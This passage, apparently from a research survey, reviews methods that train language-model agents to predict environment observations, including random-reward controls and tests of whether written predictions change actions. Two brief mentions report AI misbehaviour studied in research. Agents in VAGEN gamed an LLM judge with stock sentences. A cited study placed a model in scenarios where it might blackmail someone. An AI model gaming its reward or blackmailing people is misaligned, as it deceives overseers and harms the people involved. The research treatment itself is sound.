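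The model did learn to predict. On new ALFWorld cases, the share of predictions that met the reward threshold rose from 16.8% to 76.2%. Two human judges, who did not know which model had written each prediction, applied a stricter test and found a rise from 11% to 67%. One example suggests that the model learned what kinds of object a place is likely to hold, though it could not predict the exact contents. Before the agent went to a countertop, the model predicted a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The countertop held butter knives, forks, a spoon, a mug and wine bottles, among other things. Such predictions are useful to an agent searching a house for a knife. After RWML, the share of invalid or inefficient actions in ALFWorld fell from 59.3% to 39.5%.

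The method's ALFWorld score dropped to 3.6% when a language model judged the predictions and gave partial credit. One response that earned full marks said only that the next observation would "describe the contents of countertop 1". The same weakness led *VAGEN*'s agents to write stock sentences for their judge. Transfer depends on the starting model. On τ²-bench, the older Qwen2.5-7B struggled to use what it learned about the environment to make better decisions, while two stronger models improved substantially.

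### Self-play that keeps the written prediction

*Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-play method that also trains prediction before reinforcement learning, but within the structured format. The perplexity figures for Sokoban boards given earlier come from this study, under another title. The untrained model plays the game, describing the board and predicting the next one on each turn. A program then replaces its descriptions and predictions with the true boards, and the model trains on these corrected records.

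The table gives pass@1 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, in percent. The Sudoku puzzles use a four-by-four grid.

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | 25.6 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| Task rewards, with coordinates supplied | 52.7 | 27.6 | 39.1 |
| The same, with *VAGEN*'s accuracy reward | 44.5 | 37.7 | 0.0 |
| Coordinates supplied, with self-play fine-tuning first | 59.8 | 70.9 | 59.6 |

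Chen and colleagues report a rise from 25.6% to 59.8% in Sokoban. Most of that gain came from coordinates that the environment added to the board, and self-play fine-tuning contributed the last 7.1 points. But in FrozenLake, the coordinates added 5.5 points and the fine-tuning added 43.3. When they excluded the true current and next boards from the fine-tuning loss, the benefit disappeared, so the model needed to learn the states themselves.

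Fine-tuning also prevented a drop in coverage, the share of puzzles solved at least once in eight attempts. In Sokoban, the untrained model's coverage was 47.3%. Training on task rewards alone reduced it to 34.0% because the agent settled on a narrow set of solutions. The self-play agent reached 69.5%.

Fine-tuning on true states worked better here than rewarding accuracy during reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues think the accuracy reward interferes with the task reward, so it is better to finish learning about the environment first. However, they ran *VAGEN*'s method in their own text-based set-up, and it may work better on the original image-based tasks.

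These results support training on real transitions, but they don't show that the agent can do without the written prediction, because it still writes one. In Chen and colleagues' sample output, which may be only an illustration, the agent follows the full format by describing a Sokoban board, predicting the next one and answering Up. The predicted board has the box one row lower, which no upward push could cause.

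### Learning to predict and act at the same time

A separate prediction stage takes extra time, and the model may forget some of what it learned when it moves on to tasks. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, avoid the extra stage by training both abilities together. Reinforcement learning already produces a record of actions and the observations that followed. Their method, PaW, adds a prediction loss on those observations:

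$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}}(\theta)$$

The observation comes after the action in the training text. A language model predicts each token only from the text before it, so the observation cannot influence the action. The agent reasons freely before acting, as it would without PaW, and the prompt includes no request for a prediction.

Training on observations can go wrong, as it did for the *VAGEN* agents that treated the environment's output as their own actions. PaW separates observations from actions and applies only the prediction loss to observations. It must also limit training on details that no model could predict, such as product codes in an online shop. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the usual loss has a gradient of size $1-p$ with respect to that token's logit, so the least predictable tokens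 get the largest gradients. Lu and colleagues instead use a loss whose gradient has size $p(1-p)$, which reduces it from 0.99 to about 0.01 for a product-code token with $p = 0.01$. They also skip tokens that already have a probability above 0.2.

Two further choices limit the influence of prediction. PaW trains on only the 75% of transitions in which the agent was least certain what to do. It also sets $\lambda$ to $1 - \bar{r}/r_{\max}$, where $\bar{r}$ is the agent's average reward on the task and $r_{\max}$ is the maximum reward. The agent therefore learns less from prediction as it succeeds more often, and learns mostly from rewards once it nearly always succeeds.

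The table shows success rates averaged over three runs. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld, rewards only | ALFWorld, with PaW | WebShop, rewards only | WebShop, with PaW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 70.0 | 77.9 | 60.6 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 87.6 | 90.4 | 66.2 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 77.6 | 80.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 90.8 | 91.8 | 73.8 | 76.7 |

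All eight comparisons favor PaW, although several of the larger model's gains are within the variation between runs. On search questions, the gains were between 0.9 and 3 points. The largest gain was in WebShop, where Llama-3.2-3B rose from 4.0% to 62.2%. With rewards alone, this model almost never succeeded, so training had few successes to reinforce. Learning from observations let it improve until it began to complete purchases. A gain of this kind depends on the baseline having failed to train, which also explains some of the low scores in *VAGEN*.

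Lu and colleagues also checked whether any additional text would have helped. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and GRPO, they shuffled the observations so that these no longer matched the actions. The agent then scored 72.2% in ALFWorld and 61.2% in WebShop, far closer to the baseline than to PaW. With random tokens as targets, it scored 69.8% and 60.8%. These controls are strong evidence that the model benefits from real transitions. It is less clear what the model learns from those transitions, because a shuffled observation probably also fails to fit the earlier history. Giving the model the right history with a different action would test more directly whether it learns the consequences of actions.

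The choice of loss mattered as much as the extra data. With the usual loss, PaW scored 68.5% in ALFWorld and 57.2% in WebShop, both lower than the scores from training on rewards alone. This fits the RWML experiments, where fine-tuning also required the model to reproduce exact wording and failed.

### Prediction training on a large scale

These experiments use small models and one environment at a time. *Qwen-AgentWorld* tests a larger model on more varied work. It used reinforcement learning to teach a 35-billion-parameter model, which had no special training in prediction, to predict how environments respond. Each exercise was a single prediction, with no tools to call and no task to complete. The paper then tested the model as an agent without further training.

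| Benchmark | Kind of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command line | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (accuracy by item) | Web research | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | General digital work | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | General digital work | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 | Calling software functions | 62.3 | 71.3 |

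The last three benchmarks cover types of work absent from the prediction exercises, so the model cannot have memorized how those environments behave. However, the comparison lacks a control like the format-only model in the RWML experiments. Reinforcement learning on any demanding reasoning exercise might improve an agent's focus on long tasks. A run with the same amount of training on mathematics, for example, would show how much of the gain is specific to prediction.

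Written predictions play a large role in the Qwen team's own explanation. The team found passages in the agent's reasoning where it predicted what the environment would do before acting, although nobody had required this. The agent's explicit predictions on Terminal-Bench were right 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% after. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, and the mail server kept rejecting the address. Before the training, the agent predicted that the server would route a message before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the routing until time ran out. The training gave it the knowledge to write the correct prediction, that the server would check the recipient first, and it then added the address to the list of valid recipients.

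### Better internal states in a Rubik's cube solver

One way to test whether prediction helps without written reasoning is to use a model that cannot write any. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to solve Rubik's cubes. The network reads the colors of a scrambled cube and outputs a list of moves. It never sees the cube again after the first move, so it has to track the changes internally.

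Some networks learned only to produce moves. Others also learned to predict the color of every square after each move. These predictions came from separate output layers that the networks did not use when solving cubes. One version learned to predict colors from random moves before learning the solutions, and another learned both at the same time. The table gives the percentage of standard 3×3 cubes that each type of network solved, averaged over five runs.

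| Training | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7 | 16.9 |
| Cube states first, then moves | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| Cube states and moves together | 25.7 | 29.6 |

The joint version offers the cleanest comparison with the moves-only version, because both used the same solutions and differed only in what they had to predict. The joint version solved far more cubes, with no predictions in its output. Most of its advantage was present before reinforcement learning, which added 3.9 points to its score and 2.2 to the moves-only version's.

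Gupta and colleagues also measured how accurately probes could read the cube's state from each network's internal activity. For each cube size, they trained 41 networks with different amounts of state prediction and kept the later stages the same. Networks with more accurate internal states tended to gain more from reinforcement learning. The correlation was 0.80 for the 2×2 cube but only 0.35 for the 3×3 cube. It rose to 0.94 and 0.84 when they left out the seven networks with the least accurate states, some of which solved too few cubes to earn any reward. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it makes the relationship look stronger than it is across the whole range.

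A correlation could arise because networks with more training are better at everything. Gupta and colleagues therefore altered the networks' internal state, replacing the representation of one cube with that of another. Networks that had practised predicting states were more likely to switch to a move that suited the substituted cube, so their choices depended on the internal state.

When prediction and move training shared a fixed amount of data, the networks trained longest did best with about an eighth of it used for prediction. With a larger share, they did worse because they had too few solutions to learn from. All of these results come from a puzzle with fixed rules and fully known states, and a language model starts with knowledge that these networks lacked.

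### Training with predictions and acting without them

The methods leave different amounts of prediction in the agent's output.

| Method | When the model practises prediction | What the agent writes when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Early Experience | Before imitating experts | No required prediction |
| RWML | Before training on tasks | Free reasoning |
| Self-play fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | Structured format |
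| PaW | During reinforcement learning | Free reasoning |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Before acting as an agent | Free reasoning, often with predictions |
| Rubik's cube solver | Before or during move training | Moves only |

PaW and the cube solver give the best evidence that an agent can benefit from prediction training without having to write predictions in its output. They do not show that written predictions would add nothing. To test that, researchers would have to train one agent to predict and run it both with and without the required prediction. If the agent can reason freely, it may still predict unprompted, as the Qwen agent did, so researchers would also have to check its reasoning for predictions or remove the reasoning.

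Zhang and colleagues came close to this test in *Internalizing the Future*. Their result favors writing forecasts in the output, since mid-training on descriptions of the future helped only the agents that wrote them. The type of training may explain the conflict with PaW. Zhang's model practised writing a plan before its action, so an agent that skips the plan doesn't use what it practised. PaW's model learned what follows an action but never practised writing that before acting.

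In *EnvACE* (2026), an agent benefits from prediction both in training and at test time. One model alternates between acting and simulating the environment, which the developers call world rehearsal, and rewards for completing tasks train both roles. The trained agent beat strong baselines on four tool-use benchmarks. It improved further when it also rehearsed at test time, so training had evidently not made explicit prediction redundant.

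Robot agents have a stronger reason to avoid extra text, since a robot may have to act several times a second. Lin and colleagues found that written reasoning can harm stronger driving and robotics models. This finding concerns reasoning in general, so it supports leaving out text more than it supports training on predictions.

The saving depends on how much the agent would otherwise write. In the invented Sokoban turn shown earlier, the structured agent writes 78 words before its action, 57 of them in the state description and the prediction. Dropping those two parts would remove almost three quarters of the text on every turn. A model that reasons at length by default would save a much smaller share. Moving prediction into training adds training time, but the increase can be small. PaW made each training step about 2% longer and added no computation when running the agent.

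## The view that the gains come from side effects of training

The fourth view holds that most of the gains come from side effects of training a model to predict, and that it hardly matters whether the predictions are right. Besides teaching the model what actions do, this training updates its weights hundreds of times and has it reason repeatedly about the same kind of task. Either side effect could improve the agent.

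Che and colleagues tested this view in September 2026 by auditing RWML, which rewards a model for predicting the next observation. They repeated the training with false targets, and again with rewards decided by a coin flip. In ALFWorld, both versions still produced most of the improvement. This is the best evidence that a gain from prediction training need not come from better prediction. But the result applies mainly to a small model that could barely act before training, and the agents did not use the structured format.

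### Four versions of the same training

In each exercise, as in RWML, the model predicts the next observation from the history and an action. It answers each of about 20,000 exercises eight times, and GRPO updates the model according to the rewards. The trained versions differ only in how they earn a reward.

| Version | What earns a reward | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Nothing | The starting point for the other three |
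| True targets | A prediction close in meaning to the observation that really followed | Compared with no training, the method's whole gain |
| Mismatched targets | A prediction close to a real observation from a different exercise | Compared with true targets, the part of the gain that needs correct content |
| Coin flip | Chance, whatever the prediction | Compared with no training, the gain that remains when the reward carries no information |

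With mismatched targets, the action might be to open a microwave while the target lists the contents of a drawer in another house. The model cannot learn what opening a microwave does from such an example, but it can still learn what ALFWorld observations generally look like. Mismatching the targets therefore removes only part of the information about the environment.

Coin flips seem unable to teach anything, but they do change the model. GRPO compares each reward $r_i$ with the others for the same exercise:

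$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If five of the eight answers win the flip, those five each get a credit $A_i$ of about 0.77 and the other three each get −1.29. Training then makes the five more likely and the three less likely. These updates favor no direction on average, but each one moves the weights. An exercise has no effect only when all eight flips agree, which happens about once in 128 exercises.

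After training, the agents reason freely before each action and are not prompted to make a prediction. Che and colleagues gave every agent 64 attempts at each task, with up to 30 steps per attempt.

### ALFWorld with a list of allowed actions

In the main test, the prompt lists the actions the environment will accept. All figures are percentages. A failed action is one the environment did not carry out, for example because the command was malformed or impossible at that point.

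| Training | pass@1 | pass@64 | Prediction accuracy | Failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.48 | 56.20 | 45.75 | 63.28 |
| True targets | 37.30 | 83.94 | 57.00 | 19.35 |
| Mismatched targets | 34.55 | 83.21 | 27.25 | 14.27 |
| Coin flip | 30.41 | 87.23 | 52.75 | 19.50 |

Training on true targets raised single-attempt success by 25.8 points, compared with 23.1 points for mismatched targets and 18.9 for coin flips. The model trained on mismatched targets predicted much worse than the untrained model but succeeded three times as often.

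Coverage depended even less on correct content. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 274 tasks. Assuming that size, the untrained model solved 154 tasks at least once, compared with 230 for the model with true targets, 228 for the one with mismatched targets and 239 for the coin-flip model.

One reply is that the true targets taught the model too little for a fair test. The model's prediction accuracy rose by only 11.25 points, and coin flips alone produced a rise of 7. The scoring may also have missed some of what the model learned, because the judge, another language model, ignored details the agent could not have known in advance, such as which objects were on a countertop. A model that had learned where knives are usually kept would get no credit for it, although such knowledge helps in a search. Even so, if that knowledge had been very valuable in these tasks, true targets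 should have beaten mismatched ones by more than 2.75 points.

Defenders of prediction can also point out that the agent trained on true targets had the best single-attempt score (pass@1), which is often the more important measure because most agents in real use get one attempt. However, compared with the agent trained on mismatched targets, it did better at simple placing tasks (70.90% against 63.45%) and at cooling objects, but worse at cleaning them. With eight attempts per task, its overall lead disappeared.

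### The ranking changes without the list

When the prompt describes the command format but does not list the allowed actions, the agent has to compose a valid command itself. In ALFWorld, true targets gave the worst result of the three kinds of training under this condition. Che and colleagues had expected correct content to matter more here, because the agent's actions depend more on its own understanding. ScienceWorld does not supply a list, so they tested it only without one.

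| Training | ALFWorld, pass@1 | ALFWorld, pass@64 | ALFWorld, failed actions | ScienceWorld, pass@1 | ScienceWorld, pass@64 | ScienceWorld, prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 1.09 | 98.38 | 0.73 | 9.50 | 36.67 |
| True targets | 8.95 | 52.92 | 65.32 | 1.65 | 11.50 | 71.67 |
| Mismatched targets | 14.52 | 70.80 | 49.61 | 1.14 | 14.50 | 10.08 |
| Coin flip | 14.34 | 74.09 | 55.73 | 1.25 | 16.00 | 33.92 |

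The failed actions explain much of the ALFWorld pattern, because an agent that can issue more valid commands has more chances to finish the task. Without the list, the untrained agent carried out an average of about half an action per attempt, compared with about 10 for the agent with true targets, 12 for the coin-flip agent and 14 for the agent with mismatched targets. It is less clear why true targets should leave an agent worse at writing commands than coin-flip or mismatched targets do. On 43.3% of steps, the true-target agent's reasoning mentioned objects it had seen, more often than either of the others, so it had not lost track of its surroundings.

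ScienceWorld is a stronger test of whether accuracy helps, because true targets nearly doubled the model's prediction accuracy there. Single-attempt success was also highest with true targets, but at 1.65% it was too low to support much of a conclusion about planning. Most of the gain came from biology tasks, where success rose from 5.83% to 14.90% with true targets and to 11.15% with coin flips. Coverage was higher for the coin-flip agent, which solved 32 of the 200 tasks, compared with 23 for the true-target agent.

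### Shuffled rewards and the role of chance

Another control raises doubts about how precise these comparisons are. Che and colleagues scored the eight predictions for each exercise as usual, then shuffled the scores among them, so a good prediction could receive a bad one's reward. They did this with both true and mismatched targets.

| Training | With list, pass@1 | With list, pass@64 | Without list, pass@1 | Without list, pass@64 |
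|---|---|---|---|---|
| True targets, shuffled | 28.43 | 71.53 | 6.20 | 44.89 |
| Mismatched targets, shuffled | 31.72 | 75.55 | 11.17 | 63.14 |
| Coin flip | 30.41 | 87.23 | 14.34 | 74.09 |

Shuffling lowered success in every case, so rewarding the model for the prediction it actually made helps, even when the target is false. With the list, true targets beat all three kinds of random reward by 5.6 to 8.9 points at pass@1, which is the best evidence in the audit that an informative reward helps.

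But the three kinds of random reward also differ from each other. None of them depends on which of the model's eight predictions was better, yet pass@64 without the list ranges from 44.89% to 74.09%. The two shuffled versions are 18 points apart, about the same as the gap between true and mismatched targets in the same test. Part of this variation may come from how often each version changes the model. When all eight predictions earn the same score, shuffling the scores has no effect and the exercise produces no update, whereas coin-flip rewards almost always produce one. The rest may be due to chance in training.

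Che and colleagues appear to have trained each version once. Their error bars show how much scores vary with the choice of tasks, not how much they vary between training runs. The poor result for true targets without the list is therefore weak evidence that correct predictions hurt performance. The broader finding is more secure, because training with each of the three kinds of random reward produced much better scores than the untrained model's.

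### The same pattern in self-distillation and on the web

The audit also covers self-distillation, which teaches prediction without rewards. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, reads the next observation before predicting it. The student predicts without seeing it, and training pulls the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's. With the list, this raised single-attempt success in ALFWorld to 29.29%. When the teacher read a mismatched observation instead, prediction accuracy fell from 59.10% to 43.80%, but the student still reached 26.69% success, and its coverage was slightly higher, at 75.55% against 72.99%. The small effect of correct content is therefore not limited to GRPO.

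Che and colleagues then tried coin-flip training on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on shopping, classified-advertisement and discussion websites in which the agent sees each page as a screenshot. Training on true observations would require a second model to turn every screenshot into text, but training on coin flips does not. Single-attempt success rose from 11.48% to 12.66%, and pass@64 rose from 34.83% to 39.80%. The abstract reports the pass@64 change as a 14.3% gain, which is relative to the starting score. The agent solved 80 of 201 tasks instead of 70, and the plausible range for the net gain is 1 to 19 tasks.

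This experiment has no version with true or mismatched targets, so it shows that random rewards can help a little on websites, but not whether real prediction training would help more.

### How the trained agents behave differently

Che and colleagues point to three changes, other than better prediction, that could explain why the agents improved. The trained agents weigh more possible actions before choosing, spend less time in loops, and produce fewer invalid actions.

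The evidence for the last two is strong. With the list, the untrained agent spent 24.7% of its steps repeating a cycle of observations and actions, and each kind of GRPO training cut this to between 1.9% and 3.3%. The untrained agent also spent nearly two thirds of its steps on failed actions, even though the allowed actions were in the prompt. It carried out about 11 actions per attempt, while the trained agents carried out between 19 and 21. In the web tasks, 43.4% of attempts ended because the agent kept repeating an action, and coin-flip training reduced this to 36.6%.

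The evidence that agents weigh more options is weaker. A language model classified 300 reasoning passages from each agent by whether they compared alternative actions.

| Training | Compares actions, with list (%) | Compares actions, without list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| True targets | 12.3 | 2.0 |
| Mismatched targets | 9.7 | 3.7 |
| Coin flip | 12.7 | 8.3 |

With the list, the rise from 7.7% to 12.7% is 15 more passages out of 300, and the smaller rise for mismatched targets could be chance. The same model also marked passages in which the agent dropped one action for another, but a check confirmed only 40 of 60 such labels. Even after training, the agents considered only one action on most steps. Considering more than one so rarely seems unlikely to triple the success rate, so the drop in wasted steps is probably more important.

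At 710 fixed points in ALFWorld tasks, Che and colleagues also compared how strongly each model favored the true next observation over a false one. The relative probabilities differed by a factor of about 10,000 between the models trained on true targets and those trained on mismatched ones, yet these models tended to choose similar actions after reasoning. When the models scored actions without reasoning first, even the untrained model's preferences resembled those of the trained models. Training therefore seems to have changed the models' reasoning more than their immediate preferences among actions.

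In one example, an agent trained on mismatched targets succeeded despite a false prediction. It stood at an open microwave, holding an apple it had to heat. It wrote that the microwave would not work because no apple was inside, and considered the stove instead. It then tried the microwave anyway, which worked, and finished the task in 14 steps.

### Why an earlier control found almost no gain

The audit's result conflicts with a control experiment in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, in which a model rewarded only for well-formed output barely improved, reaching 15.1% in ALFWorld. In the audit, the same starting model reached 30.41% when coin flips determined its rewards.

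The most likely explanation is that a format reward soon stops changing the model. Once all eight answers are well formed, they earn the same reward, so every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Because the control may have made few changes to the weights, it cannot rule out an effect of repeated random changes.

The training data also came from different models. The original experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model's own attempts, in which 43.2% of actions were invalid, while Che and colleagues collected theirs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model. Although the coin flip carries no information about the environment, every prompt in the exercises contains real observations and a capable agent's commands. Reasoning about thousands of these prompts could plausibly help a model that struggles to write a valid command.

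Training can also have side effects that make an agent worse. When the original researchers kept all the easy exercises in the training data, the ALFWorld score collapsed to 2.9%. Keeping them did not cause a collapse when the data came from scripted attempts, which were cleaner.

### Random rewards in mathematics

The coin-flip result has a well-known precedent. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of problems. The usual reward for correct answers raised that score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and random rewards raised it by 21.4.

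Their explanation is that the model already had a useful method but did not use it often enough. It wrote Python code to work through the problem in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the rest. After training on random rewards, the share with code rose as high as 95.6%. Simply making the model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%. Llama and OLMo models lacked an effective version of this method, and random rewards generally did not help them.

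A random reward does not favor one habit over another, so Shao and colleagues looked for a bias in GRPO itself. The algorithm makes several small updates from one batch of answers, and a rule called clipping stops it from pushing a token once the token's probability has moved too far from where it began. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with probability 0.9 stops falling at 0.72, but its upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits only the decreases for such a token, so tokens that were already likely become more likely.

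This explanation does not apply to the audit. Che and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the probabilities could not drift and clipping should never have taken effect. When Shao and colleagues trained with one update per batch, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

Others attribute the mathematics result to memorization. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after reading only the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic, and only correct rewards improved it steadily. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also traced gains to memorized answers in Qwen models and found no such effect in Llama or OLMo. Memorization is a less likely cause in ALFWorld,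 because a model that had memorized solutions should not fail on 98% of its steps when it has to write the commands itself.

The most recent work puts more emphasis on the starting model. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems and published intermediate versions of OLMo-2. Random rewards did little for versions from general pre-training, but they raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points for versions saved soon after training switched to more specialized data. Because the problems were new, memorized test questions cannot explain the gains, and the effect is evidently not limited to Qwen.

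In another experiment, they replaced the text of every question with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in some runs rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. A prompt can therefore provide information that the reward does not, which supports the suggestion that real ALFWorld histories helped the coin-flip agent.

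In the other result, the average gain of 26.8 points came mostly from four of the eight runs, and at other stages of the same specialized training the average was as low as a loss of 11.8 points. Because luck can affect results this much, single runs are a poor way to compare true targets with coin flips. However, random rewards raised both pass@1 and pass@64 in all five settings that Che and colleagues tried, including the shuffled versions. That would be surprising if such training were as likely to harm their agents as to help them.

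In both fields, training without useful feedback can bring out abilities that a model already has, but the resulting behavior seems to differ. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that clipping under rewards that give no useful feedback makes a model more confident and its outputs less varied, whereas the coin-flip agents solved a wider range of tasks and, if anything, considered more options.

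That difference may come from a small entropy bonus in the audit's training. Many GRPO set-ups include such a bonus, which encourages a model to keep its probabilities spread out whatever the reward. A run with every reward set to zero and the bonus left on would show whether the bonus contributes to the wider coverage, but Che and colleagues do not report one.

It is also unknown whether agents built on other models would benefit. The audit's text experiments all use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its web experiment uses a vision model from the same family. Shao and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from Qwen alone, because Qwen models can show large gains without any real improvement in capability. This warning casts equal doubt on prediction methods tested only on Qwen models and on a claim that random rewards are a general substitute for those methods.

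### What changes when the agent can already act

The low starting point limits the audit more than the choice of model family does. An agent that fails on most of its steps can improve greatly just by issuing valid commands, and many kinds of training might teach it to do that. Once it acts competently, further gains may depend more on knowing what its actions will do.

The PaW experiments described earlier suggest this. Their baseline was already training on task rewards and solved 70.0% of ALFWorld tasks, and shuffling the observations removed most of PaW's benefit. In the audit, by contrast, about nine tenths of the benefit remained when the targets were mismatched.

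In the original RWML experiment, prediction training still helped after the agents had also trained on task rewards. Che and colleagues did not run that later stage. Their results explain much of the gain from prediction training alone, but do not show whether mismatched targets or coin flips would also have raised the score after task-reward training.

As evidence against this view, they cite the Rubik's cube study by Gupta and colleagues, which linked more accurate internal states to larger gains from reinforcement learning. Those networks had no broad knowledge that random updates could bring out. But Gupta and colleagues did not train any networks on mismatched cube states, so the study lacks the control that makes the audit informative.

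Finally, the audit provides little evidence about writing a prediction before each action, because its agents practised prediction as a separate exercise and then acted with free reasoning. Nothing required a model that predicted well to use its predictions when acting. Accuracy may matter more when the predictions determine what the agent does. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a world model predicts the result of each candidate action, a second network scores how promising each result is, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The success rate was 61.7% with an untrained world model and 66.4% with a trained one.

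## Whether the written prediction changes the action

The four views differ first on whether an agent uses the prediction it writes. If the structure itself or the accuracy of the predictions improves planning, the prediction must influence the action. The other two views attribute the gains to training, so they do not require the prediction to influence the action.

Experiments on agents show that the text before an action can change that action, especially when the text names an action. But no published experiment appears to have altered only the next-state prediction in the structured format, so the evidence about predictions is indirect. Some of it suggests that training can reduce predictions to stock sentences.

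### What each order of writing allows

In *VAGEN*, the agent names an action in its reasoning, predicts the next state, and then writes its final action. The prediction comes early enough to change the action, but the format leaves no room for more reasoning after it. Suppose the Sokoban agent from the earlier example correctly predicts that its plan will leave the box stuck in the top corner. To avoid the mistake, it must switch to Down, Down without first reasoning about the change.

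The prediction also stays in the agent's history, where it could affect later turns. However, Wang and colleagues do not ask the agent to compare its last prediction with the new observation, so the agent could predict wrongly on every turn without mentioning the errors.

In PreAct, the prediction comes after the action, so it can affect only later turns. GPT-4 scored slightly higher when it could reread its old predictions, which suggests that it made some use of them.

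Neither order lets the agent compare actions by their predicted results. An agent that chose by looking ahead would pick

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; V\big(\hat{s}_{t+1}(a)\big)$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+1}(a)$ is the state it predicts after action $a$, and $V$ is its estimate of how promising that state is. With four possible moves, it needs four predictions. The structured format supplies one, for the move that the reasoning has already named. That prediction can reveal that the move is bad, but it cannot show that another is better. If the agent predicts that the box will be one square closer to the target, it has no reason to reconsider, even if a different sequence would solve the puzzle immediately.

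Some predictions cannot be used to test the named action. In one sample answer published with *VAGEN*, the agent plans in its reasoning to pick up an apple, put it in a drawer and close the drawer. The prediction repeats this plan in the future tense. The answer then lists three commands, although the prompt allows two per turn, so the drawer may well have stayed open. In a drawing task, the agent wrote as its prediction that its code "will need to accurately depict the circle", which is a requirement rather than an expected result.

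### How to test whether the agent uses its prediction

The direct test is to stop the agent just before it acts, edit its prediction and see whether the action changes. If $d_t$ is the state description, $\rho_t$ the reasoning and $p_t$ the prediction, the test compares

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g, d_t, \rho_t, p_t) \quad \text{with} \quad \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g, d_t, \rho_t, p'_t)$$

where $p'_t$ is the edited prediction and everything else stays the same. Three edits are useful, and each has its own weakness.

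| Edit to the prediction | What a changed action would suggest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a false one | The agent uses the content | The false sentence may clash with the reasoning before it |
| Delete it | The agent needs something in that position | The agent may only be reacting to an unfamiliar layout |
| Replace it with filler of equal length | The agent uses the content, beyond any benefit from extra tokens | Filler is also unfamiliar and may disrupt the model |

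A model performs some computation for every token, so an agent that writes 30 extra words gets more computation before it acts, whatever the words mean. If filler worked as well as a real prediction, the benefit would come from the extra computation or the layout.

The results of all three edits are harder to interpret because the reasoning usually names an action, which the agent can copy while ignoring the prediction. A thorough experiment would repeat the edits with the action's name removed from the reasoning.

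*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a general version of the replacement test for agents. The test replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one, and the agent then regenerates the remaining steps and the answer. The agent may correct the false step or build on it in a long chain, but in the structured format only the action follows the prediction, so the agent has little chance to correct a false prediction.

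The source of the replacement text also matters. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested edits in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect, because they often read as out of place and the model ignored them or soon overrode them. Replacements the model generated itself changed its behavior much more, in some cases eliminating the blackmail or the reporting. An agent that ignored a false prediction written by a researcher might therefore still rely on its own predictions. A better experiment would sample new predictions from the agent until one differed in meaning from the original.

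### Changing an agent's reasoning often changes its action

The closest existing test is in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agent, gpt-oss-20b, has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. It observes the whole grid, reasons freely and picks one of four moves.

In one experiment, the agent received the grid from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. It then had to choose immediately. It followed the reasoning more than the grid, giving an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move it had originally chosen after that reasoning and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for that grid.

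Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent's reasoning and added a single sentence saying that its second choice was correct. This was often enough to change the agent's move. The table covers the 201 cases in which the second choice differed from the move the agent had eventually made.

| Probability of the agent's eventual move before the edit | Cases in which the agent switched to the suggested move (%) |
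|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0 |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5 |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the added text caused most of the switches. These handwritten edits probably worked better than the ones in *Thought Branches* because the agent had to choose immediately, without a chance to reconsider. The structured format also puts the action directly after the prediction, so a false prediction might have a strong effect there too.

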